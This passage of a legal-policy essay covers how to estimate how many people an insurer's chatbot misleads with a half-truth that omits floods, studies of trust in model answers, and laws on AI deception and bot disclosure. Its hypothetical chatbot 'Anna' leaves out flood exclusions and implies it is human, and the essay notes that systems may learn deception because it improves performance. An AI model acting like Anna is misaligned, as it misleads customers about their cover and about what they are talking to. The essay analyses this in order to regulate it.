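| Conversations with an incomplete answer | 40% of 60,000 | 24,000 |
| People misled | 21% of 24,000 | 5,040 |

Both the 40 per cent and the 21 points come from samples. The standard error of the first is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 500, about 2.2 percentage points, which is 5.5 per cent of the estimate. The standard error of the net rate is 3.35 points, or 16 per cent of the estimate. When two independent estimates are multiplied together, the relative error of the product is approximately

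√(0.055² + 0.16²) ≈ 0.169

That is about 850 people. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 1,670, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3,400 to 6,700.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the survey, so an expert with money left over should spend it on more respondents. Questioning 600 people in each group instead of 300 would narrow the interval to about 3,800 to 6,300, while rating 1,000 answers instead of 500 would barely change it.

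She should also avoid showing every respondent the same "typical" answer. Suppose half of the incomplete answers include the words "for example" and have a net rate of 7 points, while the other half omit them and have a rate of 35. The average is still 21, and the total is still 5,040. But an expert who tested only the milder wording would report 1,680 people misled, while testing only the blunter wording would give 8,400. It would be safer to draw perhaps 50 incomplete answers at random and show each respondent one. The interval would then have to allow for differences between answers as well as between people, and would probably be wider.

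### What the estimate takes for granted

The calculation treats the 60,000 conversations as an exact count and assumes that each involved a different customer. If many people asked twice, the calculation overstates how many customers the chatbot misled.

It also assumes that the customers who got incomplete answers were about as easy to mislead as the survey respondents, which may not be true. Customers who know little about insurance may ask the vaguest questions, and vague questions may get the least complete answers. Respondents may also read less carefully than customers because they have no house at stake, or more carefully because they are being paid to read.

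The insurer could avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning its own customers to the existing chatbot or a corrected one, then asking both groups what they thought their policies covered. This experiment would be more realistic than a survey, but it would give some customers an answer that the insurer suspects is misleading. It would be defensible only if the insurer corrected every mistake before the conversation ended.

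The choice of control group could change the estimate more than any of this. Using the control that didn't mention water damage gives a rate of 6 points, at which the chatbot would have misled 1,440 people, far below the bottom of the interval. A larger sample would not settle which rate to use.

The expert should report the number of people before any percentage, because the same 5,040 people are 21 per cent of those who got an incomplete answer but only about 0.25 per cent of all conversations.

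### Common half-truths and rare falsehoods

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand had already multiplied effect by exposure in a 2024 study of COVID-19 vaccine content on Facebook. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) describes how they combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate the effect of 13,206 links on the vaccination intentions of about 233 million American users. Unflagged links that encouraged scepticism had 46 times the impact of misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged.

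The unflagged content was less persuasive, but far more people saw it (MIT Sloan, 2024). Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* gives the example of a factual article about a healthy young person who died after receiving the vaccine, a rare event.

The same could easily happen at the insurer. Suppose the chatbot also tells 60 customers that their policies cover floods, and this false answer has a net rate of 80 points, so it misleads 48 people. The half-truth about burst pipes looks more innocent but misleads 105 times as many. A regulator that searched only for false sentences would find the flood answer and miss the half-truth.

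But the Facebook study measured persuasion, which can happen without misleading anyone. Someone who reads about the death may decide against vaccination because they wrongly think such deaths are common. Another reader may understand the risk correctly but become more frightened of it. Both count as less willing to be vaccinated, but only the first has a false belief. According to VaccineNation, the best predictor of a story's influence was how strongly it implied that vaccines were a health risk, which is consistent with either reaction.

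The insurer's expert therefore needs to ask two questions. "Would you buy separate flood cover?" measures persuasion, and accurate information, such as being told that her house stands on a hill, could change a customer's reply. "Does this policy pay for damage from a river?" has a correct answer, so it can reveal a false belief. If the people who wrongly think they have flood cover are also the ones who decide not to buy it, that would be some evidence of materiality.

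### How much people trust an answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how likely people thought a model's answer was to be correct. They recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations. Some were multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Others were trivia questions, answered by a version of GPT-4o.

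On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations had more confidence in the correct one only about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their own answers were higher for the correct one 75 to 78 per cent of the time, so these probabilities contained useful information about reliability that the explanations did not convey.

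In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and began them with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Expressions of doubt lowered people's confidence considerably. Longer explanations raised it but didn't help people distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging its answers.

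This suggests that a deployer can change how much people trust a chatbot by changing its wording. It also suggests that an expert should keep the original and corrected answers about the same length. But the overconfidence may not carry over to an insurer's chatbot. The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. Someone used to asking chatbots easier questions could reasonably have expected the models to do better.

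The models are also old. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study (one whose plan is fixed beforehand), found that newer models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, though they are underconfident on the easiest ones. The study didn't test readers, but its results mean that a chatbot that accurately reported its own confidence could still make customers too confident in its answers.

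Neither study would detect the insurer's half-truth. A homeowner could be certain, and right, that the answer about burst pipes is correct while wrongly believing that she has flood cover, and that mistake would show up only if someone asked her about floods.

### Simulated respondents

Surveys are slow and expensive, even for governments. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) cites an estimate that each survey costs the US federal government $65,000, and proposes using language models as respondents. The researcher starts a new session of a model for each respondent and tells it to play a particular person, such as a 61-year-old married woman with a high school education who leans Democrat. The sessions share no memory, so the researcher can randomly assign them to different versions of a story, as in an experiment on people.

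Arbel used nearly 10,000 simulated decisions to repeat three published studies. In one, a seller promised that there would be no fees, but the fine print allowed a $2.99 charge for each payment. Like ordinary people, all eight models rated the fee low on fairness, higher on the customer's consent, and highest on the chance that a court would enforce it.

The models were much less accurate about the size of effects. In a study of carelessness, people rated someone who skipped a precaution about 5 points more negligent on a 21-point scale when 90 per cent of others took it than when 10 per cent did. The models' ratings differed by 9.7 points on average, nearly twice as much. The models also exaggerated the effect of the precaution's cost about fourfold, although the human estimate of that effect was uncertain.

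This is a serious weakness for measuring a net deception rate, because the rate is the size of an effect. If the models doubled the effect of the insurer's omission, a true rate of 8 points would appear as 16 and pass a 15-point threshold. A true rate of 21 points would appear as 42, raising the estimate from 5,040 people to 10,080. Arbel accepts that models are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters, and he offers his method as a reference point for judges, not to decide cases for them.

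Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions about quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models' answers broadly resembled people's but varied less. They also tended to favour companies and the government, and were closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated respondents. The researchers say these first results need confirmation, and they did not test what people or models took a statement to convey.

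The lack of variety could still be a problem in a deception case. If one homeowner in six would take the insurer's list as complete, the FTC could well count them as a significant minority. A survey of simulated respondents could miss them if the answers cluster around the most common reading. A model has probably also learned from its training text that home insurance often excludes floods, and that knowledge may still affect its answers when it is told to play a first-time buyer.

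No court appears to have ruled on whether simulated respondents can replace a survey. Patel and colleagues quote Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, who wrote in 2024 that he was "a pretty firm 'maybe'" about using language models to interpret legal texts. Interpreting legal texts is a different task from estimating how many customers misread an answer.

In *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026) of the Brattle Group, a consultancy that provides expert witnesses, recommend a more modest use. They suggest using simulated respondents to find unclear or leading questions before surveying real people, but do not propose them as evidence. They also warn that nobody yet knows whether simulated respondents copy, distort or amplify errors in human surveys, such as people's tendency to exaggerate traits that others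 admire.

Starting with simulated respondents is sensible, but it would make private testing of questionnaires much easier to abuse. A party's lawyers could try a thousand combinations of questions and controls on simulated respondents for very little money, then pay for a human survey using the one that most favored their client. Judges who admit the human survey should ask about the simulations too.

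Rating the chatbot's answers is probably a better job for a language model, because people can check its work. Courts are already hearing arguments about similar methods. Mealey's *Authors* (2026) reports that in August a group of authors bringing a copyright case told a federal judge in California that their expert's use of a language model for testing was no reason to exclude his opinion.

Suppose a model rates all 60,000 answers about water damage and marks 40 per cent as incomplete. Human raters check a sample and find that it misses 10 per cent of the incomplete answers and wrongly marks 10 per cent of the complete ones. The true share is then 37.5 per cent, because

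0.9 × 37.5% + 0.1 × 62.5% = 40%

The correction lowers the number of people misled from 5,040 to 4,725. Rating every answer removes the sampling error from this step, but the expert still needs people to measure the model's mistakes.

### Access to the conversations

To begin, the expert needs records of what the chatbot told customers, which the insurer or the developer holds. An outsider could send the chatbot test questions and estimate how often it leaves out floods, but could not learn from them how many customers ask about water damage, and so could not produce the figure of 60,000. The test questions may also differ from the ones customers ask, and a chatbot that tailors its answers might treat a tester differently from a customer it has information about.

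If a court orders the insurer to provide records, the expert should draw the sample herself, because the insurer could pick 500 flattering conversations. But reading the conversations could intrude on customers' privacy. Customers tell insurers about burglaries, illnesses and divorces, and someone who mentions owning the only thatched house in her village can be identified even if her name is deleted. The court could let a neutral expert work inside the insurer's systems and take away only the ratings and a small set of answers without personal details.

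Deleting conversations quickly protects privacy but can destroy the evidence. If the insurer keeps them for 30 days, the expert can sample only the latest month. That month may be unusual, since people probably ask more about water damage after a storm. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a random 1 per cent of the year's conversations for longer, with identifying details removed. That would be 20,000 conversations, including roughly 600 about water damage, enough for the expert's sample of 500.

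Updates to the chatbot also make it harder to estimate how many people were misled. Suppose the insurer changed the chatbot halfway through the year, and the share of incomplete answers fell from 60 to 20 per cent. With 30,000 questions about water damage in each half, customers received 18,000 incomplete answers before the change and 6,000 after it, or 24,000 in total. An expert who tested only the new version and applied her result to the whole year would estimate 12,000 incomplete answers and 2,520 people misled, both half the correct numbers.

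Courts have dealt with a related problem in ordinary surveys. Expert Witness Profiler describes a case about Alexa devices in which a survey measured what consumers knew in 2024. Some of them had bought their devices years earlier and had seen many disclosures since. The survey was still relevant because it helped show what consumers knew. A judge might likewise admit a test of the current chatbot, but should not accept it as a measure of what an earlier version did.

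Dated records of the old answers would solve most of this, because the expert could sample each version separately. To find out what caused the omissions, she would also need to rerun the old version with different instructions. The insurer may be unable to provide that version if the developer has withdrawn the model, so a company that buys a chatbot should specify in its contract who will preserve old versions and for how long.

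## Laws that combine the tests, and the choices made for AI

Every test needs evidence that one side may be unable to get, such as a company's internal instructions or an expensive survey. This is partly why many laws combine tests.

Suppose the insurer prints its sentence about burst pipes and leaking appliances in an advertisement, and a company that sells flood cover sues. The company has an email in which a manager tells staff to leave floods out. The insurer has a sound survey in which hardly anyone took the advertisement to promise flood cover.

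Under a law that uses substitution, a plaintiff who proves one thing does not have to prove another. The email would spare the flood company the cost of a survey, but the insurer could still win with its own survey. A law that uses grading covers misleading statements whatever the speaker's state of mind, but bases the remedy on fault. The email would then increase what the insurer has to pay, but only if the advertisement was misleading, which the survey suggests it was not. Under a law that offers alternatives, either a wrongful aim or a misleading effect is enough, so the flood company could win on the email alone, whatever the survey shows.

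### Substitution in the Lanham Act

The Lanham Act does not require fault, but an advertisement must at least tend to deceive people. Much of the case law concerns what a plaintiff can offer in place of direct evidence of this tendency. Klass argues that the rules judges have developed are a sensible mixture of interpretation, purpose and predicted effect.

One substitute for evidence that people were deceived is proof of a literal falsehood. When a company advertised a golf jacket as made of the "best waterproof fabric you can find", a court held that the plaintiff needed to show only that the jacket was not waterproof. Judges can recognise such a falsehood without help, and most literal falsehoods do deceive people, so a survey would be expensive and add little. Klass suggests that courts may also consider lying to the public wrong regardless of its effect.

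Courts usually want more evidence for an implied claim. A competitor complained that "Kills Roaches in 24 Hours" falsely implied that an insecticide would kill every cockroach in the house. The Eighth Circuit would not halt the advertising early in the case without a survey, expert testimony or other evidence of how consumers reacted. Klass defends this caution by contrasting advertisements with conversations, where listeners can work out what a speaker implies because both sides know the purpose of the exchange. Advertisers and their readers lack this shared understanding, and the readers' backgrounds vary widely.

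Some implications are clear enough for a judge to find alone. A maker of food processors ran the headline "Robot-Coupe: 21, Cuisinart: 0". The score referred to the professional models that France's 21 three-star restaurants had chosen. Cuisinart did not make a professional model. The judge treated the headline as a false claim that Cuisinart made one, because the score would otherwise have been meaningless.

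Intent can also replace evidence of effect, as it did when the Ninth Circuit presumed that Jartran's expensive attempt to deceive U-Haul's customers had worked. Klass justifies this on the grounds that a deceptive purpose is strong evidence of a deceptive effect, and that a company that sets out to fool the public deserves condemnation even if it fails. The first justification is weaker than it seems because companies often waste money on ineffective advertising. Relying on it is acceptable mainly because the defendant can rebut the presumption, and a company that can pay for a big campaign can usually pay for a survey to do so.

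The Second Circuit uses the same substitution for damages. A plaintiff must prove either that the advertisement actually deceived consumers or that the defendant intended to deceive them, which raises a presumption that consumers were deceived.

Klass's argument for surveys is less persuasive when a chatbot is speaking. The homeowner asked a question and got a reply, so the ordinary rules of conversation apply much as they would to an employee's answer. A judge may therefore be able to say what a partial answer to "Am I covered for water damage?" implies without a survey, even if the judge couldn't safely say what a billboard implies. But it is uncertain whether competitors could use the Lanham Act in such a case, because the Act covers "commercial advertising or promotion", and a private answer to an existing customer may be neither.

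### Grading the remedy by fault

Contract law has the simplest scale of remedies, from punitive damages for a lie down to cancellation of the contract for an innocent mistake. Under England's Misrepresentation Act 1967, someone who persuades another person to sign a contract by making a false statement must pay damages unless he proves that he believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to, so the victim does not have to prove carelessness. This rule would suit disputes about chatbots, because the insurer knows how it tested its system and the homeowner does not.

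American consumer protection law also requires more proof for some remedies than for others. The FTC can order a company to stop a deceptive practice without proving any fault. To recover customers' money under section 19 of the FTC Act, the agency generally has to show that the company broke a specific rule, or that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent.

FTC civil penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation, and they depend on what the company knew. If a company breaks an FTC rule, the agency must show that the company knew the rule prohibited its conduct, or that the circumstances fairly imply that it knew. The FTC can also seek penalties for a practice it has already condemned in a contested order against someone else, but then it must prove that the company actually knew the practice was unlawful. The agency therefore sends companies notices with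 copies of its past decisions. In 2021 it sent such notices about fake reviews and misleading endorsements to more than 700 companies.

This knowledge differs from scienter in a fraud case because it concerns the law, not the truth of the statement. A company could therefore deliberately mislead people and avoid civil penalties if no rule or order had yet addressed its method. The FTC's 2026 proposal on steering would not change this, because a policy statement is neither a rule nor an order.

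Grading the remedies lets a victim get one without proving what anyone was thinking, but the lowest remedy may be nearly worthless. If the homeowner could only cancel her policy, she would get her premium back but no money to repair her flooded ground floor.

### Objective or effect: Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats objective and effect as alternatives in one of its bans. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. European competition law has long used a similar formula for agreements whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition.

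The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, confirm that the ban does not require intent. They explain that it exists to protect people's autonomy and can apply even if no human wanted the system to deceive anyone. A system might learn deceptive techniques because they improve its performance at its task. The Commission cites Ward and colleagues for this point, although their definition of deception requires the system to intend to cause the false belief.

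The ban is narrower than "objective, or the effect" suggests. The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company that tried to mislead its customers and failed completely would have the prohibited objective but might not meet these other conditions. But the Commission asks only for a plausible link between the technique and a potential distortion, so it remains open whether the ban covers a failed attempt.

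The exceptions also reintroduce fault. According to the guidelines, a system that incidentally hallucinates may fall outside the ban, particularly if its provider warned users about its limitations, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive contexts such as health and elections. Incidental manipulation also falls outside the ban if the provider took appropriate precautions where significant harm was likely. A regulator would therefore examine how careful the provider was, much as a court does in a negligence case.

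Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission gives the size of the fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly. Under that interpretation, the insurer's half-truth would probably be banned only if it caused severe losses.

### Chatbots that pass for human

Other legislators have addressed the narrower problem that people may not realise they are talking to a machine. California has passed two laws on this, which use different tests.

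California's first bot law took effect in July 2019. Steptoe's *No Bots About It* explains that legislators drafted it partly to prevent election interference, such as Twitter bots that posted about fake news. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity", but only if the person using it also has the purpose of "knowingly deceiving" the other person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot does not violate the law.

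This wording suits an operator who runs hundreds of fake voters and has strong reasons to hide it, but is poorly suited to an ordinary business that may never have considered whether customers take its chatbot for a person. According to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), the required intentions may often be hard to prove. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have amended the law but stalled in committee in August 2025.

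California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person would mistake one for a human, the operator must give clear and conspicuous notice that it is not human. This requirement does not depend on the operator's intent or on whether a particular user was fooled.

The California Legislature's analysis, *SB 243* (2025), describes the bill as addressing the risk of emotional manipulation, particularly in how chatbots respond to talk of self-harm. This helps explain the choice of test, because a lonely person can become attached to a chatbot that nobody designed to deceive him, and a law that tested for intent would not help him.

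SB 243 also uses other tests. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI whether or not a reasonable person would be misled, and repeat the notice at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. This gives operators a reason not to find out how old their users are. Although the general duty to disclose depends on whether a reasonable person would be misled, only someone who "suffers injury in fact" from a violation can sue under the statute. A successful plaintiff recovers actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) calls SB 243 the first state law on AI chatbots to expressly let individuals sue.

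The statute excludes bots used only for customer service. In California, the AI-specific rule for a chatbot that sells insurance therefore still depends on intent, while a chatbot that offers friendship has to meet an objective standard. Maine's 2025 law covers consumer trade generally and requires disclosure if a reasonable consumer could not tell that the chatbot was not human. According to DLA Piper, a plaintiff there need not prove that anyone was misled or injured. For ordinary sales, Utah uses neither an intent test nor a reasonable consumer test, and instead requires a seller that has not already disclosed its AI to do so when a customer asks.

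Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The exception uses the average-consumer standard from European law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that a provider relying on the exception must demonstrate that it applies. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the guidelines interpret the exception narrowly.

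To decide what is obvious, a provider first identifies everyone likely to use the system, including people outside its target market, and then considers how observant an average member of that audience is. The European Commission expects less of an audience that includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities, and more of one made up of professionals. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" or adding a line to the terms and conditions is not sufficient notice. One prominent notice before the conversation is usually enough, but riskier settings, which in the guidelines include insurance, are likely to need reminders. The system must also identify itself as AI if a user asks or seems confused.

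The Commission's reason for this is that people who know they are talking to a machine can decide how far to trust it. Its guidelines are not binding. The European Commission (2026) approved their content in July but postponed formal adoption until every language version was ready.

### Actors who do not exist

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8420-A* (2025), in force since June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously that an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer". A synthetic performer is a figure made with AI or other software and "intended to create the impression" of a human performer whom viewers would not recognise as any particular person. The duty applies only if the advertiser has "actual knowledge" that such a figure appears.

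The advertiser does not have to know that viewers will be misled. If an insurer commissions a video of an invented homeowner who is meant to look human, it must disclose this even if everyone at the company thinks the figure is obviously artificial. DLA Piper points out that enforcers also do not have to show a material misrepresentation that would mislead reasonable consumers, as they usually would.

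The law is simple to apply when the advertiser made the video itself. If an outside agency made it and did not mention AI, the advertiser has no duty to disclose its use and may prefer not to ask. A rule covering what an advertiser knew or should have found out would close this gap, but advertisers would have to do some checking.

The stated reason for the law doesn't match it very well. MSK, a law firm, quotes the bill's justification that synthetic performers and manipulated media "contribute to a false news narrative", but the law covers advertisements, which few people rely on for news. A better reason would be that viewers may give more weight to a homeowner's praise in an insurance commercial if they believe she is a real person.

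A first violation costs $1,000 and each later one $5,000, but Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* notes that the statute does not define a violation. If the insurer runs one video in 40 places, it owes $1,000 if the violation is counted per advertisement, or $1,000 + 39 × $5,000 = $196,000 if it is counted per placement.

### What developers say about their own models

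California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced AI models. Catastrophic risk roughly means the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. These rules are meant to let the public and the government rely on the safety information that the law requires developers to publish.

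The words "or misleading" in SB 53 cover true statements that create a false impression. The Supreme Court found that the statute in Thompson's case did not cover such statements. But SB 53 exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believes its model is harmless after ignoring its own test results has acted in good faith but not reasonably, so the exemption would not protect it. The Directors Liability Act of 1890 applied much the same test to company prospectuses.

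New York's RAISE Act will add a similar rule in January 2027. It will forbid materially false or misleading reports to regulators, according to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026).

Such reports may also become evidence in fraud cases. Pao and colleagues describe a case in which a driverless Cruise car struck a pedestrian in 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet. The company publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to tell regulators what had actually happened. When investors sued, the court found that the difference between the two accounts was enough for them to allege both falsity and scienter. A developer that files a frank risk report while reassuring investors would create the same kind of evidence.

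### The six rules compared

| Law | Test | Who must prove what | What would escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2018 bot law | Intent | The enforcer: intent to mislead about identity, and a purpose of deceiving about content to win a sale or vote | Careless silence; a bot that hides its nature but is truthful about the product; any bot that discloses what it is |
| California's SB 243 | Reasonable person; knowledge for minors | A user who sues: that a reasonable person would be misled, that there was no proper notice, and injury in fact | Bots used only for customer service |
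| New York's synthetic-performer law | Actual knowledge | The enforcer: the advertiser knew that a synthetic performer appeared and did not disclose it | Advertisers who did not know; audio advertisements; many advertisements for films and games |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Objective or effect | The regulator: a prohibited technique, an aim or effect of distorting behaviour, and significant harm or its likelihood | Minor harm; many unintended errors in a system with warnings and safeguards |
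| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Disclosure, unless AI is obvious to an average person | The regulator: no adequate notice. The provider: that the AI was obvious | Misleading answers from a chatbot that has identified itself |
| California's SB 53 | False or misleading statement, with an exemption for reasonable good faith | The Attorney General: a materially false or misleading statement. Probably the developer: that it was honest and reasonable | Reasonable mistakes; statements about lesser risks |

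No court appears to have ruled against anyone for breaking any of these rules. Most are too new for that to mean much, but the bot law is seven years old. Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* explains that it gives individuals no right to sue, though they might try to use the state's unfair competition law. A public enforcer would need evidence from inside the company of two separate intentions, and the company could avoid further liability by adding one line of disclosure. New York's statute names no enforcer, so the state's Attorney General will probably enforce it. In Europe, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes supervision of the Article 5 bans as highly fragmented.

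### A chatbot called Anna

Suppose the insurer calls its chatbot Anna, gives it a photograph of a smiling woman and never mentions that it is software. The homeowner assumes Anna is an employee. When the homeowner types that Anna must be busy with all this rain, the chatbot replies that it has been quite a day.

Under California's bot law, the name and photograph are some evidence of an intent to mislead her about Anna's identity. An email saying that "people renew more when they think Anna's real" would be much better evidence. But the enforcer must also prove an intent to deceive her about the content, so the insurer would still win if everyone there believed that Anna's answers about the policy were accurate and complete. To prove that intent, the enforcer would also need the manager's instruction to leave floods out.

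The insurer would lose under Article 50(1) even if there were no email. Anna's human name and face make it hard to argue that she was obviously an AI, and the remark about the rain should have prompted the chatbot to identify itself. If the insurer had the system built and launched it under its own name, it counts as the provider and is responsible for the failure. SB 243 would not apply, because Anna is used only for customer service. If Anna were a companion chatbot that talked with the customer every evening, the operator would have to give the customer notice that Anna was an AI, and the customer could sue if the lack of notice had injured her.

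New York's law would apply if the insurer put an AI-generated video of Anna in an advertisement, knew it was AI-generated and did not disclose that. A conversation in the chat window is probably not an advertisement, so the law would not cover it, even if the homeowner had the same false belief about the same face.

Article 5(1)(a) requires much more than mistaken identity. A regulator would have to connect the deception to a harmful decision, for example by showing that she dropped her plan to buy flood cover because she trusted what she took to be a trained employee. Losing her home in a flood might well be significant harm. If no flood came and she only felt foolish, the ban would almost certainly not apply.

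Adding "You are chatting with an AI" would resolve any problem under the rules about identity, but Anna could still leave floods out. The notice might not make the homeowner more careful. If the Hamm judges are right about how much people trust computers, it will lead some customers to check Anna's answers less.
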